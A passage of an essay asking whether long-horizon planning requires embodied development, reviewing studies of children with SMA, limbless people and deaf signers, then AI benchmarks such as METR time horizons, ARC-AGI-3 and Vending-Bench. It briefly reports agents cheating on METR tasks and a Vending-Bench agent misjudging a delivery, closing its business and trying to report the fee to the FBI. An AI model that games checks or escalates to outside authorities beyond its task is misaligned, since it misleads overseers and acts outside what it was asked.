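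Gnazzo and colleagues think that the weaknesses in working memory, processing speed and executive function are real and probably result from the disease's effect on the brain. They count the study by Mix and colleagues as evidence for this, which is odd because that study found no executive deficit.

Results for type I conflict more sharply. In 2017, Polido and others tested 12 untreated children aged three to nine with an eye tracker, which let them answer by looking at a picture for two seconds. The children matched identical figures as well as healthy children did, but were slower and less accurate at matching a figure with its colour, a capital letter with a small one, and a numeral with the written word. This could mean that a lack of movement had held back their attention and executive function. But two of the harder tasks also required knowing letters and numbers, and some children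 may not have been used to the eye tracker.

Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, studied 22 other children with untreated type I. None had ever been able to sit up by themselves, yet their median score on Raven's matrices was 120, and the lowest was 100, which is average for their age. More than half had the mildest form of type I, so they may not represent the rest, but an argument from individual cases doesn't need a representative sample.

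The only evidence about everyday life suggests the opposite. In Hong Kong, Chung and colleagues interviewed the families of 83 patients about how well the patients communicated, remembered things and solved problems. About 60% of those with type II managed independently, compared with 78% and 90% for two forms of type III, and people with type I scored lower still. But the patients were aged 1 to 40, and the study had no healthy comparison group. Carers who do a lot for a patient may also get into the habit of solving problems for them.

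### Treated toddlers and the use of the hands

Researchers can now study children with type I SMA who would have died before the new drugs. Steffens and colleagues tested 20 of them in *Cognitive function in SMA patients with 2 or 3 SMN2 copies* (2024). Eleven had cognitive scores below 85, the lower limit of the normal range, but three scored above 115. Children who had reached more motor milestones tended to score higher.

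*Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026) reports Bayley scale results for 32 treated toddlers in Milan, aged 18 to 30 months. Toddlers with better hand skills tended to have higher cognitive scores (a rank correlation of 0.647). Gross motor function, which covers larger movements such as rolling over and holding up the head, had no significant relationship with cognition. The link with hand skills remained when the researchers adjusted for gross motor function.

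This may be the most favourable result in the SMA literature for the view that planning grows out of bodily action. It suggests that studies of crawling and walking have concentrated on the legs when the hands matter more. Piaget's daughter opened the matchbox with a finger, and the type II toddlers who did so well in the French studies could sit up and handle toys.

However, some items on the Bayley cognitive scale require a child to reach for or handle objects, so poor hand control could lower both scores. Biagi and colleagues reply that the cognitive scale gives credit for achieving the goal, however slowly or clumsily. That reduces the problem, but a child who can't pick up a block at all still fails the item. Hand skill was also related to language, even more strongly than to cognition (0.753). We would expect this if the disease affected the brain as well as the muscles, because children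 with more severe disease would then do worse at everything. With so few toddlers, the study could also easily have missed a moderate relationship with gross motor function.

The correlation in the toddlers' scores also can't establish whether hand use is necessary, because it doesn't show whether any child with very poor hand control thinks normally.

### The missing protein

The body makes SMN in many tissues, including the brain. The European Neuromuscular Centre convened 28 specialists in early 2025 to discuss whether type I SMA might be a disorder of brain development, and they agreed on a way to screen children for such problems (ENMC, 2026). Gnazzo and colleagues describe experiments in which mice with too little SMN produced fewer new neurons in the hippocampus, an area that Pezzulo and colleagues connect with planning. In mice with severe SMA, damage to the cerebellum also impaired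 social behaviour and communication, independently of the loss of motor neurons in the spine.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1*, describe two children whose IQ scores were 40 or below. A brain scan of one showed abnormal areas in the white matter, which connects different parts of the brain. Both children had moved and spoken very little, and Yang and colleagues think a lack of schooling may also have contributed. Any of these factors, or all of them together, could explain the low scores, which makes the scores hard to interpret.

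Researchers have tried to separate the causes by counting copies of SMN2, a backup gene that makes small amounts of the protein. In a study of 40 children identified by newborn screening, 14 had below-average cognitive scores, and 10 of those 14 had only two copies. But children with fewer copies usually have weaker muscles too, so the result fits either explanation. Children also do better when treatment starts before they have symptoms, but this fits either explanation too, because early treatment protects both their muscles and whatever the protein does in the brain.

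When someone lacks most of a protein that the brain needs and has never walked, poor executive function could result from the missing protein or from the lack of walking. Normal executive function is still evidence that walking isn't necessary for it, because the missing protein is unlikely to have helped.

The successes have a different limitation, because these people still had a lot of bodily experience. Children with type II see the room from a chair, pick up spoons and toys, and travel wherever adults take them. Their results are good evidence that people don't need to crawl or walk to develop normal executive function, but much weaker evidence that people don't need to use their hands.

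### People born without limbs

People born without arms or legs provide a better test of whether hands are necessary, because their brains usually develop normally. In 1973, Kopp and Shaperman reported that a child born without limbs, who therefore could not handle objects as an infant, developed normal cognitive abilities. One well-documented case is enough to show that a person can learn to think without grasping things, but this one doesn't show how well the child later planned.

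In eight experiments published in 2016, Vannuscorps and Caramazza found that adults born with missing or very short arms generally recognised, predicted and remembered hand actions as well as other people did. This is evidence against some psychologists' theory that we understand other people's movements by simulating them with our own motor system. If that theory were right, someone who has never had hands should be worse at predicting what a hand will do next. Planning often requires predicting what others will do, and these results suggest that a planner can predict movements it could never make.

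Supporters of the simulation theory can point to an earlier brain-imaging study by Gazzola and colleagues, in which two people born without hands watched someone grasp an object. Areas that controlled their own feet and mouths became active, so they may have been simulating the goal with the body parts they would have used. This is a reasonable reply, but it means accepting that the particular limb doesn't matter. People born without arms often write, eat and type with their feet, which gives them practice in choosing actions to reach a goal.

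History also provides evidence about much longer plans. Arthur MacMorrough Kavanagh was born in Ireland in 1831 with only stumps for arms and legs. He travelled overland to India, managed a large estate, sat in Parliament for well over a decade, and had much of the village of Borris rebuilt. He must have had to arrange materials, money and workers, and no laboratory test requires planning on nearly that scale. However, nobody measured his executive function, and he was rich enough to employ people who could do some of the planning for him. His case is strong evidence that people can plan without ordinary limbs. It doesn't show that they can plan without acting on the world, because he led a very active life and even rode horses, strapped into a special saddle.

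### Cerebral palsy

Some people with cerebral palsy have much less control over their movements than Kavanagh had. But cerebral palsy results from damage to the developing brain or from its abnormal development, which can also impair thinking. Abilities vary widely. According to *Communicative Development Inventories (CDIs) in etiologically diverse developmental conditions*, about 36% of one group aged 2 to 18 understood no communication, while in other studies the number of words that children could say or sign varied greatly.

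Bodimeade and colleagues found weaker executive function in children whose cerebral palsy affected only one side of the body. Most of these children learn to walk and can use one hand well, so lack of movement is unlikely to be the main reason for their weaker executive function. It is therefore risky to blame lack of movement for the planning problems of more severely affected children, who may have more extensive brain injuries.

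Success is again easier to interpret than failure. The Irish writer Christy Brown had severe cerebral palsy, and as a child he could reliably control only his left foot. He used it to write an autobiography and later a long novel. A novelist has to keep a story consistent over hundreds of pages and keep working on it for months or years. Brown could do that after a childhood with very little movement, although he could act on the world with one foot, and his mother taught him to read.

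### Language as a rival explanation

Brown, Kavanagh and the French toddlers all had plenty of language. Perhaps they learned to plan by talking with other people and to themselves, and movement matters mainly because it gives most children something to talk about. The two influences are hard to separate in the SMA studies, because the children who move least often speak least. Mix and colleagues cite evidence that young children with type II have larger vocabularies and learn grammar earlier than other children. By contrast, in *Expressive language and social communication abilities in children with spinal muscular atrophy*, 13 of 15 treated children with type I had learned to speak, but their scores were below the normal range. If type I children plan worse than type II children, a lack of speech could be the reason.

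Most deaf children move about normally, so the effects of language can be studied separately from those of movement. More than nine in ten have hearing parents, few of whom can sign when the child is born, and many of these children spend their first years with little language they can fully perceive. Deaf children of deaf, signing parents have full access to a language from birth. If deafness itself impaired executive function, both groups would have difficulties, whereas a lack of early language would cause them only in the children who learned to sign late.

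In 2015, Marshall and colleagues compared working memory in deaf and hearing children aged 6 to 11. They used two nonverbal tests that required children to process information as well as store it. The eight deaf children who had signed from birth did as well as the 28 hearing children, but the 19 deaf children who had learned to sign later did worse. Across the children, those with larger vocabularies did better, even after adjustment for age and reasoning ability.

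Eight children is a very small group, but a larger study had a similar result. In 2017, Hall and colleagues had parents rate their children's everyday self-control, working memory and other executive skills. The ratings of 42 deaf children who had signed from birth were normal for their age and similar to those of 45 hearing children. The same year, Botting and colleagues reported that 108 deaf children, most of whom had not had this early access to sign, did worse than 125 hearing children on a range of nonverbal executive tasks. The children's language could statistically account for the difference in executive function, but not the reverse. A follow-up found that children's vocabulary predicted their executive function two years later, but their executive function did not predict their later vocabulary.

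These studies suggest that children who move normally can still have trouble with executive function if they get too little language, so bodily experience is probably not sufficient for it. The studies do not show that language is necessary, because the late signers did somewhat worse on average and many presumably did fine.

Critics object that the deaf parents of early signers may differ from hearing parents in more than language. Deaf parents have usually expected and prepared for life with a deaf child, and their children's deafness is more often genetic, whereas infections that cause deafness can also damage the brain. This seriously weakens comparisons between early and late signers, and is one reason to give more weight to the follow-up study, which tracked the same children over time.

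The other objection is that hearing itself plays a role. Planning involves sequences, and Conway and colleagues proposed that children learn to handle sequences through sound, which always unfolds in time. Hall and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a task in which children respond to a series of positions and gradually get faster if they pick up its hidden order. Hearing children, deaf children who had signed from birth, and deaf children with cochlear implants all learned the order. So neither hearing nor full access to language from birth seems necessary for this kind of learning.

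### Talking oneself through a plan

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky proposed a way language could help people plan. Adults first guide a child through a task with words ("Now find the corner pieces"). The child then says similar things aloud while working alone, which psychologists call private speech, and eventually says them silently. If Vygotsky was right, anything that stops children from talking to themselves should make them plan worse.

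Lidstone, Meins and Fernyhough tested this prediction in 2010 by giving Tower of London problems to children aged 7 to 10. While solving them, the children either repeated a word aloud, which makes it hard to say anything else even silently, or did a second task that did not involve words. With the usual procedure, repeating a word made no difference. The researchers suspected that the children were moving the balls without planning, so they changed the procedure to make the children plan ahead. The children then did worse when they had to repeat a word. On problems of medium difficulty, repeating a word most affected the children who normally talked to themselves the most.

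This is better evidence than a correlation, because the children's planning got worse when the researchers prevented them from using speech. Speech made a difference only when the children had to plan. The result shows that these children used speech to plan, but not that they couldn't have learned to plan without it.

Some adults apparently can plan without using language. Williams, Bowler and Jarrold found in 2012 that having to repeat a word substantially impaired most non-autistic adults on the Tower of London planning puzzle, but not autistic adults. Repeating a word interferes with inner speech, which both groups used to remember lists, so the autistic adults could use inner speech but seem to have planned in some other way. Fedorenko and Varley describe people who lost almost all their language after a stroke but could still solve logic problems and find their way around.

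A follower of Vygotsky can answer that all these adults grew up with language, which may have shaped their thinking before they stopped using or needing it. Defenders of embodied development make the same argument about movement in adults who become paralysed. Both replies are reasonable, but testing them requires studying people who missed the experience in childhood. People who missed language are especially hard to study, because it is difficult to explain a planning task to someone who knows no language, and many have also suffered neglect or isolation.

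### What human cases cannot test

All the people in these studies grew up in a living body. Even a child with type I SMA who never sat up got hungry, felt pain, looked around the room, and learned that crying brought an adult. Each of these experiences involves a signal from inside the body or an action with a result. Someone who believes that planning depends on embodied development can therefore accept that crawling, walking and grasping are unnecessary, and still argue that these other experiences were enough.

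That position has some merit, because each case removes some kinds of experience and leaves others that might take over. Children may not need any particular one of legs, hands or early language, but they may still need at least one way to act on the world and find out what happens.

No human case could settle whether long-horizon planning requires learning through a body. A child who could not control any muscle, including those that move the eyes, could not answer a question or show a plan. Even if brain recordings solved that problem, the child would still have a heartbeat, a sense of touch, and a brain that evolved to control a body. A language model that has learned only from text has none of these, and no person's development shows what an agent can learn without them.

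## What current AI systems can plan and carry out

Unlike the people in those studies, most language models have never controlled a body of any kind. Researchers have tested systems built around these models on programming tasks, unfamiliar games, simulated businesses and real engineering work, and the results have been very uneven.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It publishes newer estimates in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and gets them as follows:

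1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal, and a program can check whether the agent has reached it.
2. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Some tasks have no reliable human times, so METR uses estimates instead.
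3. METR connects an AI model to a harness with suitable tools and has it attempt each task six times.
4. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got a good score by cheating, and correct the scores.
5. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task in human time. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%.

The research organisation Epoch AI describes the curve in *METR Time Horizons* as a logistic regression on the logarithm of the human time. In symbols:

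P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In February 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours and its 80% horizon at 63 minutes. These figures imply that β is about 0.53, and that the model would complete about 80% of tasks that take a person an hour and 66% of those that take four hours.

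The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not the agent's working time or the amount of work. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. An agent therefore has to keep track of what it has done and revise its approach, but it doesn't necessarily have to foresee the later problems before it starts.

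### From minutes to hours

METR's estimates have grown quickly. Its original paper attributes this growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and better reasoning and tool use.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
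| Claude Mythos Preview | early version, tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR lowered its figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 to about 12 hours in March 2026, after correcting a mistake in regularisation, which keeps a fitted curve from becoming too extreme. The corrected figure is still very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so it failed too few to show where its limit was. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so it gives only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview.

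Two later analyses tested the method. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

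*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a LessWrong post by ErnestScribbler (2026), examined the human times. METR leaves out the people who failed a task, and counting them would raise the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, which would put Claude Opus 4.6 anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. That range matters a great deal for forecasting when AI will automate programming, but much less for the dispute about embodiment, because the necessity claim gives no reason to expect success at 5 hours and failure at 28.

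A more serious limitation is that METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while a real project often has a vague goal and depends on things that colleagues know but nobody wrote down. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. METR also applied the method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Horizons there also grew exponentially but differed in length, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

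METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a useful test involves deciding what is worth finding out, and a long research project requires many such decisions.

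### Games without instructions

An agent can complete a long programming task by trying things until the tests pass. That approach scores poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games from the non-profit ARC Prize, because the score depends on how few actions the agent takes. The games come without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what each action does, infer what counts as winning, and work out how to get there. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. For each level, ARC Prize compares an agent's number of actions with the median among the people who completed that level.

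When ARC Prize launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% under the Standard harness. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same harness and 99.9% under another, the Provider Adapter, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The two harnesses differ in what the model keeps between requests. Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it wrote for itself and loses the reasoning behind them. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

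Changing the harness made more difference than any increase in reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% under the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort under the Standard harness. OpenAI had already described a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was retained and long conversations were condensed.

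The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models because it treats them all alike. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing a model with a person, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Either way, the result is a reason to be cautious about attributing failure at a long task to the lack of a body. In March 2026, a score of 0.50% on games that ordinary people can solve looked like good evidence that models without bodily experience couldn't explore and plan. Within six months, better models raised that score to 62.7%, and better memory accounted for most of the remaining gap.

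Astra's notes are also some of the clearest evidence that an AI system plans before it acts. It invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record where objects were, what rules they followed and which actions to take next. One note listed, in order, three changes to make to two moving mechanisms. In another setup, PRO-LONG, Astra could run its own code. It wrote programs to find routes through a maze, predict where guards would walk and compare its predictions with what happened. These programs and notes amount to a world model, which Astra built during the game and used to choose actions. At maximum effort under the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

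ARC Prize does not claim that Astra matches human intelligence in general. The games are small, and the same action always has the same result, so an agent that has worked out the rules can rely on them and doesn't have to deal with disruptions such as a supplier going bankrupt. The number of actions doesn't show how many Astra planned in advance. The games also draw on very basic knowledge, which children may acquire by moving about and handling things, but Astra may have acquired it from people's writing.

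### Running a business and finishing a project

Neither METR's tasks nor the games last long enough to test whether an agent remembers what it was told months earlier. Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs introduced in 2025, tests this with a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a small daily fee. It has to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the takings, over a conversation far longer than the model can process at once. Each decision is easy, but making thousands of them consistently is difficult.

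The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with more money on average than the one human participant, but some of its runs collapsed. In one, the agent assumed that a delivery had arrived before it had, failed to restock the machine, decided to close the business, and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. A person who had run a kiosk would probably have waited another day for the delivery. Such breakdowns did not tend to happen when the model's working memory filled up, so a full memory doesn't explain them.

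Later models did better. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in a harder version that simulates a full year. This is respectable evidence that the model can stay coherent over a simulated year. But staying in business is much easier than planning well, and Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000.

The longest practical example is the 2026 conversion of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, to the programming language Rust. AI agents did the work in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Such a conversion involves many steps that depend on one another, and a mistake in one part can break another. But the original program already specified what the new one had to do, so the agents didn't need to decide what to build. The engineer could also correct early mistakes before they spread, so it is hard to tell from the outcome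 how much of the planning the engineer did.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work with much less guidance. They gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, though the outcome fits METR's finding about judgment.

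OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives figures on a much larger body of real work, its own researchers' use of coding agents. Between March and October 2026, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours. Success depended heavily on the type of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring the training of a model and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists planning experiments among the tasks agents still do poorly, and says that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

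These figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours on OpenAI's real work, compared with at least 16 hours for the best model on METR's tasks. The gap is wider at higher reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for instructions that were ambiguous or impossible to follow. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from differences in how long the tasks take people, since an employee who knows a project may finish in minutes what takes METR's contractors hours. The researchers may also have given agents harder tasks as they improved, which would hide some progress.

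Naam's comparison is a good argument against reading METR's numbers as the length of job one can safely hand over to an agent. It is a weaker argument that agents need embodied development, because they complete 35% of tasks that last most of a working day. Their unreliability would support that claim only if it seemed to result from the lack of a body, and trouble with server code doesn't obviously result from that.

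The companies may have better evidence about long research projects. METR examined AI-driven research at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. OpenAI has already replaced Astra with a newer version. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, the company reports a gain of 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments.

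### Robots and household tasks

Robots have bodies and language models don't, but the longest tasks robots complete are much shorter. In January 2026, the company Figure showed a humanoid robot emptying and reloading a dishwasher in about four minutes, and called it the longest and most complex task a humanoid had completed by itself. Figure's demonstration shows that the robot could do the task, but not how often it succeeds. Two months later, another company, Physical Intelligence, reported tasks of up to about 15 minutes, such as cleaning a kitchen, after giving its robots a memory of recent video and written notes. As in ARC-AGI-3, better memory made longer tasks possible.

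The comparison is unfair to robots because a robot can fail even with a perfect plan. Suppose clearing a table takes 20 grasps and each succeeds 95% of the time. A robot that cannot recover from a failed grasp will finish the job only 36% of the time.

When a robot fails a task, its design partly determines whether engineers can tell if the cause was a bad plan or poor movement. Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI*, distinguish two designs. Hierarchical systems have separate parts for perception, planning and movement, so engineers can check whether the plan would have worked. End-to-end systems use a single model to turn camera images into movements, and may never produce a plan that engineers can inspect. Many recent household robots use some version of the end-to-end design. In a 2025 competition with 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulation,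 the winning end-to-end system earned 26% of the available credit, but engineers can't tell from such a score how much of the loss was due to planning.

Researchers can separate the causes of failure by having the simulator handle the movements. *EmbodiedBench* (2025) did this with household tasks based on ALFRED's simulated home. The model chose whole actions such as "pick up the apple", and the simulator performed them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 64% of these tasks. When models had to control a robot arm's movements directly in another part of the test, the best of them, GPT-4o, completed only 28.9%. The tasks were different, so the gap doesn't measure motor difficulty alone, but it suggests that movement and perception cause much of the trouble. Planning errors still accounted for many of the remaining failures in the simulated home, and these models are now old.

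In Butter-Bench, a 2025 test by Andon Labs, language models directed a real robot vacuum cleaner through the stages of delivering butter to someone in an office. The robot has no hands, so it could not fail by dropping things. The best model scored 40%, while people who controlled the same robot remotely averaged 95%. The models had particular trouble planning movements through space in several steps. A model told to turn until it faced something might turn too far, become disoriented and never recover.

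The butter-delivery result is probably the most favourable to embodied development of any from current systems. The models had difficulty with space, which crawling seems to teach infants about, even when the task involved no gripping. However, the models dated from 2025, and delivering butter doesn't require long plans. They may also have struggled for a simpler reason than lacking a bodily history, since developers had trained them mostly on text and given them little practice at steering anything.

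Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Embodied Intelligence*, write that embodied systems often depend on rigid, task-specific control and have limited ability to reason over long horizons. They propose adding language models to robots to supply the planning. If long-horizon planning came from acting in a body, robot engineers would have less reason to get it from models that learned from text. The survey is a general overview, however, and acknowledges that it has few empirical examples.

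People who think agents need embodied developmental learning can fairly reply that today's robots haven't had it, since engineers typically train them on recordings of people performing tasks. The robots' short planning horizons therefore show that a body alone isn't enough for long-horizon planning, though few people thought it was, and they hardly test whether developmental learning is needed.

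### How much this counts against necessity

If long-horizon planning requires embodied development, a machine without that development should fail at it. Current systems already contradict this prediction if a task of several hours with many dependent steps counts as long-horizon. They don't succeed every time, but a person who finished half of such tasks would clearly have the ability. Doubts about METR's exact numbers don't affect this conclusion much, because even the low end of the range is several hours.

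METR's tasks may take a lot of work but little foresight, since an agent that writes some code, runs the tests and fixes whatever breaks may never look more than a step or two ahead. This is a good objection to using the tasks as evidence of deep planning. It is less convincing as a defence of the claim that embodied developmental learning is necessary, because people also look only a few steps ahead and complete long projects by relying on experience and fixing mistakes as they go. ARC-AGI-3 also partly answers the objection, because aimless trial and error scores poorly there and Astra wrote down ordered plans before acting on them. How well such planning works on puzzles with disguised wording is a separate question, which bears on what the models have learned.

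Human involvement is a stronger objection to some of this evidence than to the rest. Somebody else chose the goal in nearly all of these tests, but an agent can still plan for a goal it was given, as the builder did for her clients. Dividing the work into parts and noticing when it has gone wrong, however, are part of carrying out a long plan, so the agents deserve less credit for the Bun conversion if the supervising engineer did much of either. Nobody helps during the attempt in METR's tests or in ARC-AGI-3, so supervision cannot explain the successes there.

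The objection is strongest for research. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that OpenAI staff credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though agents helped carry them out. One researcher who trains the models thought people were still better at seeing which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure this would last. Choosing a direction that will still look sensible six months later is a large part of planning a research project, and at present people mostly do it.

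Those who think embodied development is necessary can therefore narrow their claim to say that, without it, no machine will manage an open-ended project by itself for months. None of the tests above contradicts this, because none has an agent run a real project for that long without anyone checking its work. But the narrower claim needs its own argument, because the arguments from crawling, grasping and navigation don't explain why a six-month programming task would require a body if a 12-hour one doesn't. The agents' known weaknesses over longer periods, such as losing track of a delivery or choosing a poor research question, could have several causes other than a lack of embodied development.

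## Competing explanations of how machines plan

A finished task doesn't show how the agent finished it. A builder might be good at long projects because she has read about hundreds of them, has practised, works things out on paper first, keeps a good calendar, or rarely makes mistakes. Researchers have offered a counterpart of each explanation for AI systems, and all of them could be partly true. The differences matter to the dispute about embodiment because only the first explanation, learning from what people have written, gives anyone's bodily experience an obvious role.

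### Plans learned from people's writing

Language models learn from text that includes recipes, repair manuals, building schedules and many accounts of plans that went wrong, nearly all of it written by people with bodies. To predict such text well, a model has to predict, for example, what happens after someone pours concrete in freezing weather, so it may absorb both common plans and the facts that make them work. The model would then have second-hand experience, meaning knowledge of bodily life that comes from text or video made by people rather than from its own actions.

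Text can carry a lot of information about the physical world. Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), whom Ma and Narayanan cite, found that they could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from a language model's internal activity as it processed the place's name. The model had apparently learned a rough map from text alone.

If models plan mainly by recalling what people wrote, they should do well on familiar problems and badly on problems with the same structure in unfamiliar words. Researchers have tested this with Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. The planner can pick up, put down, stack and unstack blocks, but it can hold only one at a time and can't move a block that has another on top (*Search, Fail, Recover*, 2026). If block A is on block B and the goal is to have B on A, the planner has to unstack A, put it down, pick up B and stack it on A.

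PlanBench, a set of planning tests that Valmeekam and colleagues introduced in 2023, includes Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version of Blocksworld. "Pick up" becomes "attack" and "unstack" becomes "feast", but the rules stay the same, so the renaming would not affect a program that works only from the rules. The usual set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, according to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025).

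The early results fitted the recall explanation well. GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and almost none of the disguised ones. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, solved about 98% of the ordinary problems and 53% of the disguised ones. Newer models solve nearly all of the problems. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Google's Gemini-3-flash averaged about 97% on four PlanBench datasets, including Mystery Blocksworld, without special help.

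Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks from eight kinds of puzzle, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They then made a disguised version of each task by replacing every name with a random string. The models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. The table shows how many tasks each system solved.

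| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a conventional planning program) | 234 | 234 |

Every language model that solved any ordinary tasks did worse without meaningful names, so the names do help. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in 2026, solved only 14 fewer tasks without them, so recall of familiar phrases can't explain most of its success.

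The model might still have recognised the puzzles despite the disguise. Corrêa and colleagues read its written reasoning and found that it regularly identified four of the eight disguised puzzles, including Blocksworld, and never identified the other four. If recognition explained its success, the disguise should have reduced the number of tasks it solved more on the puzzles it didn't identify. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group, dropping from 104 to 97 on the puzzles it identified and from 141 to 134 on the others. The model could have recognised a puzzle without saying so in writing, but the equal drops make recognition a poor explanation of most of its success.

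The disguised puzzles are evidence against the idea that models only retrieve finished plans, but models could still have learned general planning methods from text. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch. This well-known strategy wastes moves but works for any number of blocks, and Gemini could have learned it from a textbook.

### Practice on tasks that a program can check

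Models may instead learn to plan by practising. A survey of reasoning agents by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) describes a common form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts the same problem several times and a program scores each attempt. The training algorithm then makes the choices in better-than-average attempts more likely and those in the others less likely.

Suppose a model tries 16 times to fix a bug and four attempts pass the tests. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. In the usual version of the method, each passing attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each failing attempt gets about −0.6. The weight applies to the whole attempt, so in a passing attempt, an early decision to read the error log gets credit even if it helped only forty steps later. Over many problems, this could favour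 early choices that make later success possible.

This explanation predicts that agents will plan best where a program can check the results. Agents are strong at programming and weak at research judgment, which fits the prediction, although judgment may also just be harder. METR (2026) notes that developers can train models on anything a program can grade, so its own gradable tasks are likely to overstate performance on real work. It also found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, while those for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. But METR attributes the shorter horizons partly to poor perception, so they aren't clear evidence about planning.

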